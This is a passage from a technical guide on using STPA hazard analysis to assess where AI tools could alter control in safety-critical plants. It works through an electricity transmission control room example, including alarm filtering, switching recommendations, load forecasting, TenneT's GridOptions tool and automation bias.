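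The matrix describes the plant on the day the AI arrives, but operators' skills may decline afterwards. Bye expects operators to move from running plants by hand to monitoring and reviewing. He asks whether they will still be able to step in after a long period of inactivity, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will have the skill at all. He has no measurements, so the rate of loss is unknown. The concern affects every entry that relies on an operator taking over. Bye also suggests that wrong assumptions in AI-assisted designs could leave hidden faults in a plant. Operators would then have to deal with those faults just as they were getting less practice. Analysts can date each assumption about skill and name the feedback that would show it no longer holds, such as simulator results or each operator's hours on manual control.

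### Ranking without failure rates

An organisation can rarely act on every flagged link at once. Even without failure rates for the AI, it can roughly prioritise the links using three facts about the plant.

The severity of a link depends on the losses it traces to, using the levels that stakeholders agreed for those losses. A link that leads to deaths ranks above one that leads only to lost production.

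The analyst next identifies the independent feedback that would remain if the AI were wrong, meaning information about the same state of the process that reaches the controller without passing through the AI or anything the AI depends on. The executives in Crombie's example have four other sources of information about risks on paper: readiness reviews and work on critical technologies, strategic materials and the industrial base. An analyst would still have to find out whether those sources draw on the same documents as the language-processing system, because if they do, they offer less protection than four independent sources would.

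The last fact is the time to intervene. Analysts can estimate a margin:

Margin = time until correction is too late − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

At the chemical plant, operators have two minutes to respond in the fastest overheating case. If they would need 40 seconds to notice that the alarm summary was wrong, 60 to check the full list and 30 to stop the batch, they would take 130 seconds in total, which is 10 seconds too long. Telling them to be careful would not fix this, so the plant would need an earlier warning, a faster way to stop the batch, or an automatic trip that does not involve the AI. If possible, the estimates should come from timed exercises with the least experienced crew that might be on shift.

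The simplest way to combine the three values is to sort links by severity, then by the amount of independent feedback, then by time margin. One weakness is that a severe link with hours of margin ranks above a slightly less severe link with none. Showing all three values beside each link lets people argue for exceptions.

Turning the values into scores and multiplying them can give an arbitrary ranking, though it looks more precise. The numbers only label levels, so their products have no meaning. Suppose severity and lack of feedback are each scored from 1 to 3. A link with severity 3 and a feedback score of 1 gets 3 points, while a link with severity 2 and a feedback score of 2 gets 4 and ranks first. If the team had numbered its severity levels 1, 4 and 9, the totals would have been 9 and 8, and the order would have reversed with no change in the plant.

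Counting flagged links has a similar fault. Poh criticises earlier studies, including France's study of four automated parking systems, for comparing designs mainly by the number of unsafe control actions or scenarios found. Poh wants criteria that suit the particular system. In an overlay, the count also depends on how much detail the analysts put in the diagram. Splitting "maintenance" into three boxes could triple its flagged links without making the plant more dangerous.

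This kind of ranking shows where an error would do the most harm with the least chance of correction. It helps analysts decide which links to examine first, but it is a poor basis for declaring a link safe or unsafe. It doesn't measure probability, so the top-ranked link may never cause trouble if the AI there is excellent, and one near the bottom may go wrong every day. Ranks from different sites can't be added up or compared with a numerical risk target.

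Whether this is enough for a regulator depends on what the operator is claiming. Mascherona and colleagues explain that UK law requires operators to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, and that this principle does not require them to quantify the risk. They must argue, with evidence, that any further reduction would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A ranked overlay could help show where they looked for improvements. But nuclear operators normally must also show that the remaining risk is tolerable, using probabilistic analysis against numerical limits. The ranking can direct that work but not replace it, and Bye likewise thinks that nuclear plants using AI will still need probabilistic analysis to establish how safe they are.

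### Recording gains

AI can also strengthen control, and an overlay that recorded only new dangers would be biased against adoption. The gains usually appear where the as-is model marks an element as missing or weak. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a paper on hazard analysis for AI systems, lists missing feedback loops among the possible causes of an unsafe control action, so a tool that supplies the feedback may remove a cause. If the operators have no display of the water flow rate, software could estimate it from the valve position and the temperature. In the Dutch welfare case, where nobody tracked error rates, a tool that grouped similar complaints could reveal a fault that individual caseworkers could not see.

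The analyst should trace a gain the same way as a danger, by following the new feedback to a decision, a responsibility and a hazard. Sometimes the trace can't be completed. For example, grouping the complaints achieves nothing if no one has the responsibility to read the groups and the authority to have the program changed. The analyst can also ask whether the gain requires AI. A flow meter would give the operators the water flow rate more directly than an estimate would, and it would fail in more familiar ways.

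Analysts should record gains and dangers separately rather than combine them into a net score. Poh notes that TCAS has helped prevent numerous mid-air collisions, but the Überlingen collision occurred with TCAS working on both aircraft. The prevented collisions were a reason to keep the system. The Überlingen collision was a reason to re-examine its missing link to air traffic control, and a net score would have hidden that reason.

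### Choosing who should control what

The overlay shows which responsibilities AI could take over or share, but not who should hold them. Poh's thesis provides a framework for answering that question in air traffic, though the framework is not specific to AI. He applies it to urban air mobility, meaning on-demand flights over cities by new kinds of aircraft, which would add a lot of unpredictable traffic to the airspace.

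Poh begins with a high-level STPA and uses its scenarios to derive requirements. From these he works out a set of responsibilities, each with the information, commands and feedback it needs, without yet assigning them to controllers. He then considers which controller should have each one. With *m* possible controllers and *n* responsibilities, and no sharing, there are *m*ⁿ possible assignments, so three controllers and four responsibilities give 3⁴ = 81. The chemical plant also has 81 if each of its four responsibilities can stay with its current controller, pass to AI, or be shared between the two.

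Nobody could analyse all of these for a real system, so Poh uses the scenarios to narrow the choice. Some scenarios suggest that a particular controller should have a responsibility, or that two responsibilities should go to the same controller or to different ones. He calls these preferences assignment constraints. He judged that a suitable assignment could help with 28 of 55 scenarios. In 21 of the 28, it was better for the aircraft to resolve potential collisions, alone or together with air traffic management on the ground. In five, it was better for air traffic management to do it alone. In the remaining two, it was better to give this task and a related check to the same controller. Poh first explored the preferences that affected the most scenarios.

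He then compared two arrangements. In one, air traffic management resolved all conflicts between aircraft, and in the other the aircraft resolved them among themselves. Air traffic management kept the other four responsibilities in both, so any difference in behaviour had to come from moving conflict resolution. He recorded whether each scenario could still occur under each arrangement and, if it could not, the assumption behind that conclusion. For instance, aircraft could avoid a newly erected crane sooner than a controller on the ground could direct them around it, assuming their sensors detected it from far enough away.

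Central control was better in dense or rapidly changing traffic, because air traffic management could see all the traffic and deal with several conflicts together. The aircraft had fresher information about their surroundings, and a fault in one did not prevent the others from avoiding a collision. But they had to agree among themselves before moving, which took longer when more aircraft were involved. Poh chose a hybrid in which either party could resolve a conflict, depending on the traffic. This choice was conditional on engineers being able to build the hybrid and on it not introducing a serious new problem, such as confusion over which mode the system was in.

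The comparison produced 19 criteria for distinguishing the arrangements, and Poh found nine of them in earlier research on the same choice. This is encouraging, but he did both the analysis and the comparison with earlier research himself, using a limited selection of studies. Most of those studies used simulations to count conflicts and collisions. His method explains why one arrangement might do worse in a given situation but doesn't estimate how often it would. We can't tell from the number of criteria whether the ten additional ones are important or trivial.

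In his framework, Poh designs the control behaviour first and then fits controllers to it, whereas the overlay starts with an organisation that already has controllers, contracts and habits. His comparison of arrangements also needs loss scenarios, which STPA produces only in step 4. The overlay therefore comes earlier and serves as a filter, since asking whether AI could alter a decision takes less work than writing scenarios for every possible arrangement. For the top-ranked decisions, the organisation can then use Poh's comparison, with its current arrangement as one of the options. For example, it might compare operators who decide alone when to stop the batch with operators who receive a recommendation, and leave everything else the same.

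His assignment constraints can also record what the search for combined effects finds. A "different controller" constraint could become a "different supplier" constraint for the tool that proposes start-up settings and the tool that checks them. Separation is not always safer, however. Poh recounts that the early design of the robot for the Space Shuttle's tiles had one controller for the arm and another for the stabiliser legs, so the arm could extend before the legs were in place and tip the robot over. Giving both to one controller prevented many such scenarios. The chemical plant's control computer already operates both the water valve and the catalyst valve. If an AI tool took over only the water valve, two controllers would have to issue their commands in the right order.

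## A worked example: an electricity transmission control room

A transmission system operator is a company that runs a high-voltage grid, which carries power from large producers to regional networks. The example below applies steps 1 and 2 of STPA, and then the overlay, to one such company. It is based on public descriptions, most of them about TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid. A real analysis would need interviews, logs and reviewers from the company itself.

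*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the fullest of these descriptions. Koster watched eight operators in TenneT's control room for the 110 and 150 kV grid over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. TenneT did not allow recording or photography, and two half-shifts are a small sample of a job that changes with the weather.

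### Losses, hazards and boundary

Three losses are enough for the example:

- L-1: Death or injury
- L-2: Loss of electricity supply to customers
- L-3: Damage to grid equipment

The hazards are:

- H-1: Grid equipment carries more current than it can safely bear (L-1, L-2, L-3)
- H-2: The grid could not keep supplying its customers if one more component failed (L-2)
- H-3: Voltage or frequency is outside its permitted range (L-2, L-3)
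- H-4: People are inside the safety distance of live or moving equipment (L-1)

Congestion, the problem operators deal with most often, occurs when the flow on a line or transformer approaches or exceeds its limit. H-3 is listed separately because a grid can have voltage problems without congestion. According to *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026), gaps in voltage control contributed to the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. H-4 covers substation staff, whom the control room must warn before it moves a switch near them.

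H-2 restates grid engineers' N-1 rule, which requires the grid to carry its load with any one component out of service. Koster reports that operators sometimes let the loading calculated under this rule reach 100 to 120 per cent, knowing that the failure of the wrong component would then cause an overload. When they do, they enter H-2 on purpose. Analysts can keep the hazard on the list if they add a constraint for what must happen next, such as "If the grid loses its redundancy, operators must restore it within an agreed time." They should also record that operators enter H-2 deliberately, because a tool that enforced N-1 without exception would prevent it.

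The system boundary includes the regulator, the company and the physical grid. To keep the model small, the box for the grid also contains the power stations, regional networks and maintenance crews connected to it, and TenneT's separate 380 kV network, which switching at 150 kV can affect. Weather and electricity prices are part of the environment. This is a severe simplification. If a power producer used AI to plan its output, the example could only show that use inside the grid box.

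### The control structure

The control structure has five controllers above the grid: the regulator, company management, operational planning, the control-room operators, and the automatic protection and control equipment. The table lists what passes between them.

| Between | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator and management | C-1 Operating and security rules; C-2 Tariff decisions | F-1 Incident reports; F-2 Congestion revenue report |
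| Management and planning | C-3 Security limits for planning | F-3 Planned risks and postponed maintenance |
| Management and operators | C-4 Shifts, training and procedures | F-4 Event reports |
| Planning and operators | C-5 Day-ahead switching plan; C-6 Approvals for maintenance outages | F-5 Reports of forecast errors |
| Planning and grid | None | F-6 Load measurements and producers' schedules |
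| Operators and automation | C-7 Settings for automatic controls | F-7 Alarms |
| Operators and grid | C-8 Switching commands; C-9 Redispatch requests and orders | F-8 Line loading, voltage and frequency; F-9 Producers' replies |
| Automation and grid | C-10 Trip and reclose commands; C-11 Generation and voltage adjustments | F-10 Local currents and voltages |

The evidence for the 11 control actions and 10 feedback paths is uneven. Koster saw operators use F-7, F-8, F-9, C-8 and C-9. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022), a general review of control centres, is the source for the automation. It describes automatic control of generation, equipment that reconnects a line by itself after a fault, and automatic voltage control, which was then becoming normal. Most of the links above the control room are inferred, and F-5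 is the one to check first. Operators often discover that a forecast was wrong, but interviews would be needed to establish whether the people who made the forecast hear about it.

The diagram separates planning from operation, though the same people may do both. According to Viebahn, Kop and colleagues in *GridOptions Tool*, TenneT's operators themselves check each evening whether the next day's grid will be secure. Regional operators handle maintenance and simple switching in their own area, while a senior operator oversees the whole grid and handles the harder congestion problems. Because these two roles have different authority, a fuller model would give each its own box.

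One event that Koster observed illustrates most of the entries in the lower half of the table. The forecast had shown no congestion on one connection, but a senior operator saw its loading rise to 110 per cent (F-8) and began to prepare a backup plan. Alarms confirmed the problem at 120 per cent (F-7). The operator thought of two ways to reroute the power and tested both in the control system's study function, but neither helped enough. Redispatch, in which producers change their output, would have taken too long. The operator therefore isolated a section of the network (C-8), which ended the overload but removed N-1 security, and then asked two producers in turn to reduce their output (C-9). While waiting for them, the operator began looking for the cause by comparing the producers' schedules with their actual output.

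The authority C-9 carries depends on the state of the grid. In the normal and alert states, producers can refuse a request, and TenneT may pay them to agree. In an emergency, the operators can order them to comply. An AI tool that sent redispatch messages would therefore gain authority when someone declared an emergency, without any change to its software or permissions.

### The matrix

There are 36 elements: 21 arrows, five decisions and five process models (one of each per controller), and five controlled processes (every box except the regulator). With six AI use classes for each element, there are 36 × 6 = 216 cells.

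A full matrix would have 36 rows. The shorter version below lists, for each class, the elements where AI could attach. Each use of AI appears only where its output first enters the control loop. Otherwise, an alarm filter would appear three times, under the alarms, the operators' beliefs and their decisions.

| Class | Control actions | Feedback | Decisions | Process models | Controlled processes | Could attach | Flagged |
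|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | None | F-1 to F-9 | None | All five | None | 14 | 13 |
| Advising | None | None | All but automation | None | None | 4 | 4 |
| Preparing | C-1 to C-9 | None | Automation | None | None | 10 | 9 |
| Bounded control | C-4 to C-9, C-11 | None | None | None | None | 7 | 7 |
| Open-ended control | C-5 to C-9, C-11 | None | None | None | None | 6 | 6 |
| Embedded | None | None | None | None | All five | 5 | 5 |
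| Total | 22 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 46 | 44 |

AI could attach in 46 of the 216 cells, and 44 of those are flagged because they trace to a hazard. The other two are AI that summarises the congestion revenue report and AI that drafts tariff decisions, whose traces lead only to financial effects. An analyst who thought that low tariffs would limit maintenance could extend both traces to hazard H-1, and would then have to flag these two uses as well.

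Some of the empty cells depend on assumptions. The example assumes that protection equipment measures and trips locally, through circuits with no outside data connection, so nothing can attach to C-10 or F-10. It also assumes that only people can issue the regulator's rules and the company's security limits, although AI may draft them. A site with networked protection relays would get more flags.

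The matrix rules out disappointingly little and is more useful as a list of places to ask about. Tracing removed only two cells, because almost everything in the diagram already mattered for safety, and 32 of the 36 elements have at least one flag. Several flags are for AI uses far from the control room, such as assigning shifts (C-4) or approving routine maintenance outages (C-6).

In *AI systems in the energy sector*, Heymann, Huang and colleagues started from AI systems instead of a control structure. They chose six that they considered promising for electricity transmission and scored each against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it uses streamed data or is a black box, and whether its failure could cause widespread harm. Automatic control of the grid's layout ranked riskiest. Their approach gives a clear ranking and could suit a regulator with hundreds of systems to sort. However,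 none of the six systems filters alarms, and no criterion covers what else the operator can see if the system is wrong.

Ordinary automation can cause the same changes. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a Swedish thesis on control-room work, describes how the Nordic operators are replacing telephone calls with automatic activation for one kind of reserve used to restore the balance between supply and demand. In the example, this would move a command from C-9 to C-11. Whether or not the new system contains AI, the operator no longer speaks to the producer and misses anything else the producer might have mentioned.

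### AI that filters alarms

When a grid company upgrades its protection and control equipment, the number of alarms usually rises steeply. Marot and colleagues describe operators swamped by unnecessary information and call for intelligent support in managing alarms. A tool that did this would be in the informing class and attach to F-7. The arrow from the automation to the operators would remain, but the operators would see only a selection of the alarms. This selection would affect what they believe about the state of the grid and therefore their decisions to switch or redispatch, which could contribute to H-1, H-2 and H-3.

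The operators still get good feedback about an overload. A wall of shared screens shows the grid's loading under both N-0 and N-1, next to a map of the network. Koster found that operators under pressure sometimes watch only the loading bars. In the event described above, the operator noticed the overload before the alarms confirmed it. But the loading display isn't fully independent of the alarms, because both reach the room through the same monitoring system.

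Other faults do not appear on the loading display. If a protection relay lost its power supply, the line it guards would carry current as usual until a fault occurred that the relay failed to clear, so an alarm might be the only sign of the problem. Treating F-7 as a single arrow hides the most important distinction, and the analysts should split it into alarms for faults that another display would also show and alarms that are the only sign of a fault. Filtering the first kind could be a clear gain, since it would leave operators more attention for the second.

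The class-level analysis doesn't show which alarms a given product would hide or how often operators would open the full list. It also doesn't show how the product would behave on a stormy night with hundreds of alarms, when it may have few similar nights to learn from.

### AI that proposes switching actions

In a substation, lines connect to heavy conductors called busbars, and couplers join one busbar to another. Opening a coupler splits the substation in two and changes how current divides among the surrounding lines. The resulting layout is the grid's topology. Changing it can relieve an overloaded line at little cost. But the number of possible layouts is enormous, and *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes transmission operators' use of the technique as minimal.

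A tool that proposes layouts belongs in the advising class. It can support planning, where there are hours to check a proposal, or real-time operation, where there may be minutes. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents a real-time assistant, demonstrated on a simulated grid, that finds several switching actions in less than a second. The assistant tests whether each action would leave the grid N-1 secure and lets the operator choose. In both uses the operator still makes the decision, but from a set of options that the tool has narrowed.

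The operator keeps two kinds of feedback. Before switching, they can run their own study of the proposed layout, as the operator in Koster's event did with two ideas that did not work. After switching, they can see the effect in the live loading. The study is a weaker check than it looks if it uses the same grid model as the tool, because a wrongly recorded switch position would cause errors in both. The study also takes time, which the tool does not reduce. An operator who knows that the tool has already tested N-1 security may well skip the study when a line is overheating.

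The quality of the proposals depends on what the tool leaves out, and an analyst can't tell that just from knowing what type of tool it is. *InnOpTEM*, a German research project, developed four approaches to the problem and concluded that operators would still have to check the results extensively for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power shifting into lower-voltage networks. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensible way to find such omissions. The team showed operators proposed layouts, asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why, and turned the answers into constraints for the software.

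People's reactions to advice also need testing. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had grid operators solve scenarios with and without a prototype recommender, and examined their performance, mental workload and trust. Interest has since moved to language models. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from the US national laboratory NLR, discusses whether a chatbot could be trustworthy enough to help control-room operators, and identifies abnormal conditions as the situations where they most need assistance. The overlay would classify such a chatbot as either informing or advising, depending on its output.

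### AI that forecasts load for planners

Planners approve maintenance outages and switching plans based on their beliefs about tomorrow's demand and generation, which form their process model. An AI forecast is in the informing class and feeds directly into that model. If it underestimates demand, planners could approve an outage that leaves the grid without enough capacity, which traces to H-1 and H-2.

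Machine learning may already be part of the as-is control structure here. Heymann and colleagues describe a demand forecasting tool from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, that combines two statistical learning methods and needs very little human input. Transmission operators across Europe use it for studies looking weeks to years ahead. Many companies would therefore be choosing between an old model and a new one, and the comparison should include the old model's errors.

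Those errors can be considerable. The forecasts in TenneT's control room came out every one to three hours, were often incomplete and did not include the causes of the problems they predicted. Operators compensated by checking the forecasts against weather reports, market prices and producers' schedules. Operators can still use these sources after a new forecasting tool arrives, though some of the sources probably depend on the same weather forecast as the tool.

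The load itself is the only fully independent check on the forecast, but it arrives too late for the planner. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes a trade-off in which uncertainty falls but time pressure rises as real time approaches. An error made the day before, when there was more time, can become an emergency for the operator. F-5 is therefore important, because without it the planners might keep trusting a forecast that their colleagues had learned to distrust.

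An analyst who knows only the class of product cannot tell how large the errors would be or on which days they would occur. A model with a lower average error could still do worse on the rare days that threaten the grid. It also matters whether a product gives one number or a range, because a planner who sees a range can prepare for the bad end of it.

All three links lead to loss of supply, so they cannot be ranked by severity. The alarm filter ranks first because operators have no independent feedback to replace some of the alarms. The real-time switching tool ranks second and the day-ahead forecast third, because both can be checked independently but the switching tool leaves less time to do so. A company's own measurements could reverse this order, for instance if a timed exercise showed that operators always had enough time for a study.

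### TenneT's GridOptions tool

The class-level analysis can be compared with GridOptions, a product in use. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room, though one of them works for TenneT. It recommends grid layouts that would prevent congestion over the next day. The first version covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where solar parks have multiplied.

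Viebahn and colleagues describe how the tool finds its recommendations:

1. It calculates the flow on every line for each permitted layout and time of day, under both N-0 and N-1. With so many cases, it uses a fast approximation that leaves out voltage.
2. It keeps the layouts that stay within limits for the longest periods.
3. It joins these into strategies, each of which gives a layout for every time step of the day, by searching for the cheapest path from morning to night. "Cheapest" depends on how much weight the search gives to line loading, the number of switching actions and the number of open couplers, so the tool repeats it with many different weights.
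4. It groups similar strategies and picks about 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
5. It recalculates those with the full simulation software that the operators already use.

These methods are search and optimisation, and machine learning is mentioned only as one idea for speeding up the tool. In the overlay, GridOptions is still an advising tool for the planning decision.

Operators see a table of strategies. For each time step, it shows the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above the warning levels. The usual layout, with every coupler closed, appears for comparison. An operator can open the detailed results for an hour, see which lines each failure would overload, and look at a drawing of the switches to change. The operator then chooses a strategy, perhaps using information the tool did not have, or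 chooses none.

Simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. Viebahn and colleagues also report a significant improvement on the strategies operators usually consider, but they left the detailed evidence for a later paper, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The first deployment differed slightly from the design. TenneT gave the operators a fixed shortlist of strategies because calculating new ones every day took too long, and the operators would have had to understand each new strategy before they could use it safely. Each day the tool runs only the last step, to show how the strategies on the list would perform. Developers revise the list about once a month after discussing new candidates with the operators.

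In a later study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) had all eight senior operators use the tool for 11 small tasks. No operator failed a task, and four needed no help. Two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The group scored 90 out of 100 for task success and about 69 for trust in AI tools.

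Only three operators took part in the remaining tests, and the researchers had chosen two of them because they did well in the first round. These three rated usability at about 92 and workload at zero. A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were easy, so it is weak evidence of what the workload would be on a night with several overloads at once. According to the study, no test included a poor suggestion from the tool. The good scores therefore show that operators can navigate GridOptions, but not that they would notice its mistakes.

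Work on the tool has continued. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents faster ways to search for day-ahead strategies. Koster and colleagues (2026) say that GridOptions still gives one-way advice. They sketch an interface in which operators could hold one substation fixed, ask for a new calculation and compare the results. In the overlay, this would add an arrow from the operator to the tool. It would also introduce a new risk that an operator in a hurry rules out the best option by mistake.

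### Would the overlay have found the same issues?

The comparison is biased in favour of the overlay, because the example draws on the same publications that report the issues. A fair test would need analysts who had never heard of GridOptions to work from a description of the control room as it was before TenneT introduced the tool. The table can still show which kinds of issue the procedure helps identify and which it misses.

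| Issue in the GridOptions studies | Would an analyst have reached it? |
|---|---|
| The search for strategies leaves out voltage | Yes. The planning decision also traces to H-3, so the analyst would ask what the options take into account |
| Strategies depend on an uncertain forecast | Yes. Sorting the flagged links by data source puts the tool and the forecast together |
| Nobody tested a poor suggestion | Yes. The ranking asks what would reveal an error by the AI |
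| New strategies every day would overload operators | Partly. Estimating the time to check an option raises the problem, but only operators could say how many are too many |
| Another tool adds to a crowded set of screens | Partly. It shows up in a count of the tools each person uses, but in no single cell |
| Some switches cannot be operated remotely | No. C-8 covers all switching commands with one arrow |
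| Some operators had questions about the substation drawings | No. This depends on the interface |

A more detailed model would have exposed the problem with the switches. Some commands operate the equipment directly, while others need a person to travel to the substation, where they may stand close to the equipment. Under the test for splitting arrows, these are two control actions, and the one involving a person also traces to H-4. Modelling could not have predicted which drawings would confuse an operator, however detailed it was.

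The dependence on the forecast matters more than its single row suggests. GridOptions takes its data from the forecasting software, so it cannot offer solutions for an overload that the forecast misses. During the event Koster observed, a strategy table based on the forecast would have shown that connection as uncongested. An early warning that the day was departing from its forecast might have helped the operator, but better algorithms for choosing layouts would not have.

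In the user study, operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches each strategy would change. This is reasonable with a fixed shortlist, but the list changes about once a month, and an operator who has stopped looking at the drawings could choose a revised strategy while remembering the old one. The study did not observe this, but an analyst should record the possibility in an overlay entry beside "operator checks the switching actions", since the check depends on a habit that the tool encourages operators to drop.

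## From flagged links to unsafe control actions, requirements and adoption decisions

A flag from the overlay marks a place where AI could alter control. In steps 3 and 4 of STPA, analysts work out how that change could lead to harm and what would prevent it. The tool that recommends switching actions to transmission operators in real time is a useful example for both steps, because the operators may have only minutes to check each recommendation.

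### Writing unsafe control actions

In step 3, analysts check each control action on a flagged link for four types of unsafe control action. A controller can fail to provide the action, provide it when it should not, provide it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Analysts write each unsafe control action as one sentence in a fixed form, which contains the controller, the type, the control action and the context, and ends with a link to the hazard. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that provides a shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving.

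The analysts must first establish who issues the control action. The switching tool only advises, so the operators still issue the command (C-8 in the electricity example). The tool's recommendation is information they receive, and the analysts consider it in step 4 as a possible cause of an unsafe command. A bounded-control tool would have unsafe control actions of its own.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
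|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: Operators do not provide a switching command when a line is overloaded and nothing else will relieve it in time [H-1] |
| Provided | UCA-2: Operators provide a switching command when the new layout would overload another line [H-1] |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-3: Operators provide switching commands in an order that overloads a line before the new layout is complete [H-1] |
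| Wrong duration | UCA-4: Operators stop a series of switching commands before the grid can again withstand the failure of one component [H-2] |

One type of unsafe control action can produce several entries. Operators could also provide a switching command while someone is too close to the switch, which leads to H-4. The duration type suits continuous actions such as braking. A single switching command has no duration, so UCA-4 concerns a series of commands. Leaving a temporary layout in place for too long is the same type as UCA-1, because operators are failing to provide the command that would reverse it.

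None of these sentences mentions AI, and operators could do all four things today. The analysts can therefore ask whether the tool would make each one more or less likely. The hope is that it would make UCA-1 less likely, because a tool that finds a workable layout in seconds could help operators who would otherwise find none.

The context has to be the true state of the grid. "Operators switch when they wrongly believe the layout is safe" mixes the unsafe action with one explanation for it, and an analyst who starts with that statement may not look for others.

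### From an unsafe control action to loss scenarios

Analysts used to search for causes by starting at the unsafe control action and working backwards round a diagram of the control loop, which listed a couple of dozen things that could go wrong. Thomas reports a complaint that this felt ad hoc compared with step 3. His newer procedure works from the top down. It begins with four broad scenarios for each unsafe control action, one for each part of the loop in which the trouble could lie. For UCA-2, they might be:

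| Part of the loop | General form | Scenario for UCA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The controller receives correct information but still acts unsafely | The operators' own study shows the second overload, but they follow the recommendation |
| Feedback | The information does not adequately show the true state | Neither the tool nor the study shows the overload, because both use a wrongly recorded switch position |
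| Control path | The controller acts safely, but the process receives an unsafe command | No operator sends the command, but the substation receives it from the tool, which runs under an operator's login |
| Controlled process | The process receives no unsafe command but behaves as if it had | Nobody sends a command, but a fault opens the coupler |

For the control path and the controlled process, the analyst reverses the unsafe control action, assuming that the operators do the right thing and asking how the grid could still end up in the dangerous layout. The four parts of the loop and the four types of unsafe control action combine into 16 patterns, so a reviewer can quickly see whether the analyst has left one out.

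The analysts then look for broad solutions, refine the scenarios with more detail about the design, and look for more specific solutions. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), an earlier set of slides, recommends refining a scenario only if the analysts have not yet found a solution. This is convenient for an organisation that has not chosen a product. The control-path scenario in the table already has a solution, which is to give the tool an account that cannot send switching commands, so the analysts do not need to work out how the software might send one.

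Where refinement is needed, analysts can ask people who know the system why the controller would act that way. On one real project, this identified useful causes in under 15 minutes. For a more thorough search, Thomas gives a general controller model with six places to look: the controller's responsibilities, its decision rule, its beliefs, how it interprets new information, its current state, and any other inputs.

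Under the model, operators may follow a recommendation against their own study for quite different reasons. They may be responsible for clearing overloads within a set time. Their rule may be to accept any layout that the tool marks as secure. They may believe that the tool has newer data than the study, or take the lack of a warning to mean that the layout is safe. They may be dealing with another overload, or a colleague may have told them that the study function is unreliable today. A warning label on the recommendation would help with only some of these causes.

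Thomas also describes a way to find causes that don't involve a failure. For the Mars Polar Lander, the analyst assumes that the touchdown sensor worked as specified, so it would signal a landing only if vibration in the leg exceeded a threshold. The analyst then asks the engineers what could shake the leg that hard in the air. Their answers would include the legs unfolding and the jolt from the parachute.

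The same reasoning works for a switching tool that nobody has built yet. The analyst assumes that the software meets its specification and still recommends a layout that overloads a line. Its model of the grid must then differ from the real grid. Engineers can list the likely differences, such as a wrong switch position, a line limit that was lowered for hot weather but not updated in the model, or a missing lower-voltage network.

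### Scenarios that need no model, and scenarios that do

Once analysts have the scenarios, they can sort them by whether a different product could resolve them, and act now on any that it could not.

In the scenario where advice arrives too late to check, suppose a line can carry its overload for ten minutes, and operators need five minutes for a study, two to decide and four to switch. That makes eleven minutes, so operators would not have time for the full check even if the tool responded instantly. If a faster computer cut the study to three minutes, the total would be nine, and the tool would have one minute to produce its advice. These figures are invented, but a company could measure its own without knowing anything about the AI.

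Two other scenarios are similar. The people who design the displays determine whether operators still see the measured line loading once the tool is in use. Noticing that the recommendations are getting worse depends on someone having that responsibility, the necessary records and the authority to withdraw the tool, and buying a better model would not give anyone that job.

Other scenarios depend on the product:

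| What the organisation needs to know | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| How often the tool recommends a layout that would overload a line | Tests on past and simulated overloads |
| What it does with missing, contradictory or unusual measurements | Tests with faulty data and rare grid conditions |
| Whether its expressed confidence is a good guide to its errors | Comparison of stated confidence with results |
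| Whether it fails in the same cases as the operators' study | Tests of both on the same cases |
| What an update changes | A repeat of all the tests on the new version |

For these, an organisation can use the class-level analysis to decide what to test, but not to predict the results or list every unusual input in advance. A supplier's engineers may know of weaknesses that nobody in the control room would think of, and some weaknesses will appear only in use.

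### When operators trust the advice too much

The scenario in which operators follow a bad recommendation depends on people at least as much as on software. Automation bias is inappropriate reliance on automated output that leads people to look for less information themselves or to miss errors. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews the evidence for specialists in nuclear risk. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an operator might overlook an overload that the tool did not flag, which could lead to UCA-1. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice despite contradictory evidence, which could lead to UCA-2.

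Medicine has the most controlled studies. In a large randomised study, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases with help from AI. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Stein describes the harm as more than three times the benefit, which is true of the 2.9-point gain but not of the 4.4-point gain. Adding explanations to the biased AI did not reduce the harm by a statistically significant amount, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level.

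AI advice can also be very helpful. In a more recent trial on chest pain, GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. But an average can hide harm. Assuming the gains and losses in the 13-state study average out over many cases, AI would reduce overall accuracy only if more than about 20 to 28 per cent of its advice were biased. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that operators do better on average with its tool, even if the tool misleads them on the few nights when the grid is at risk.

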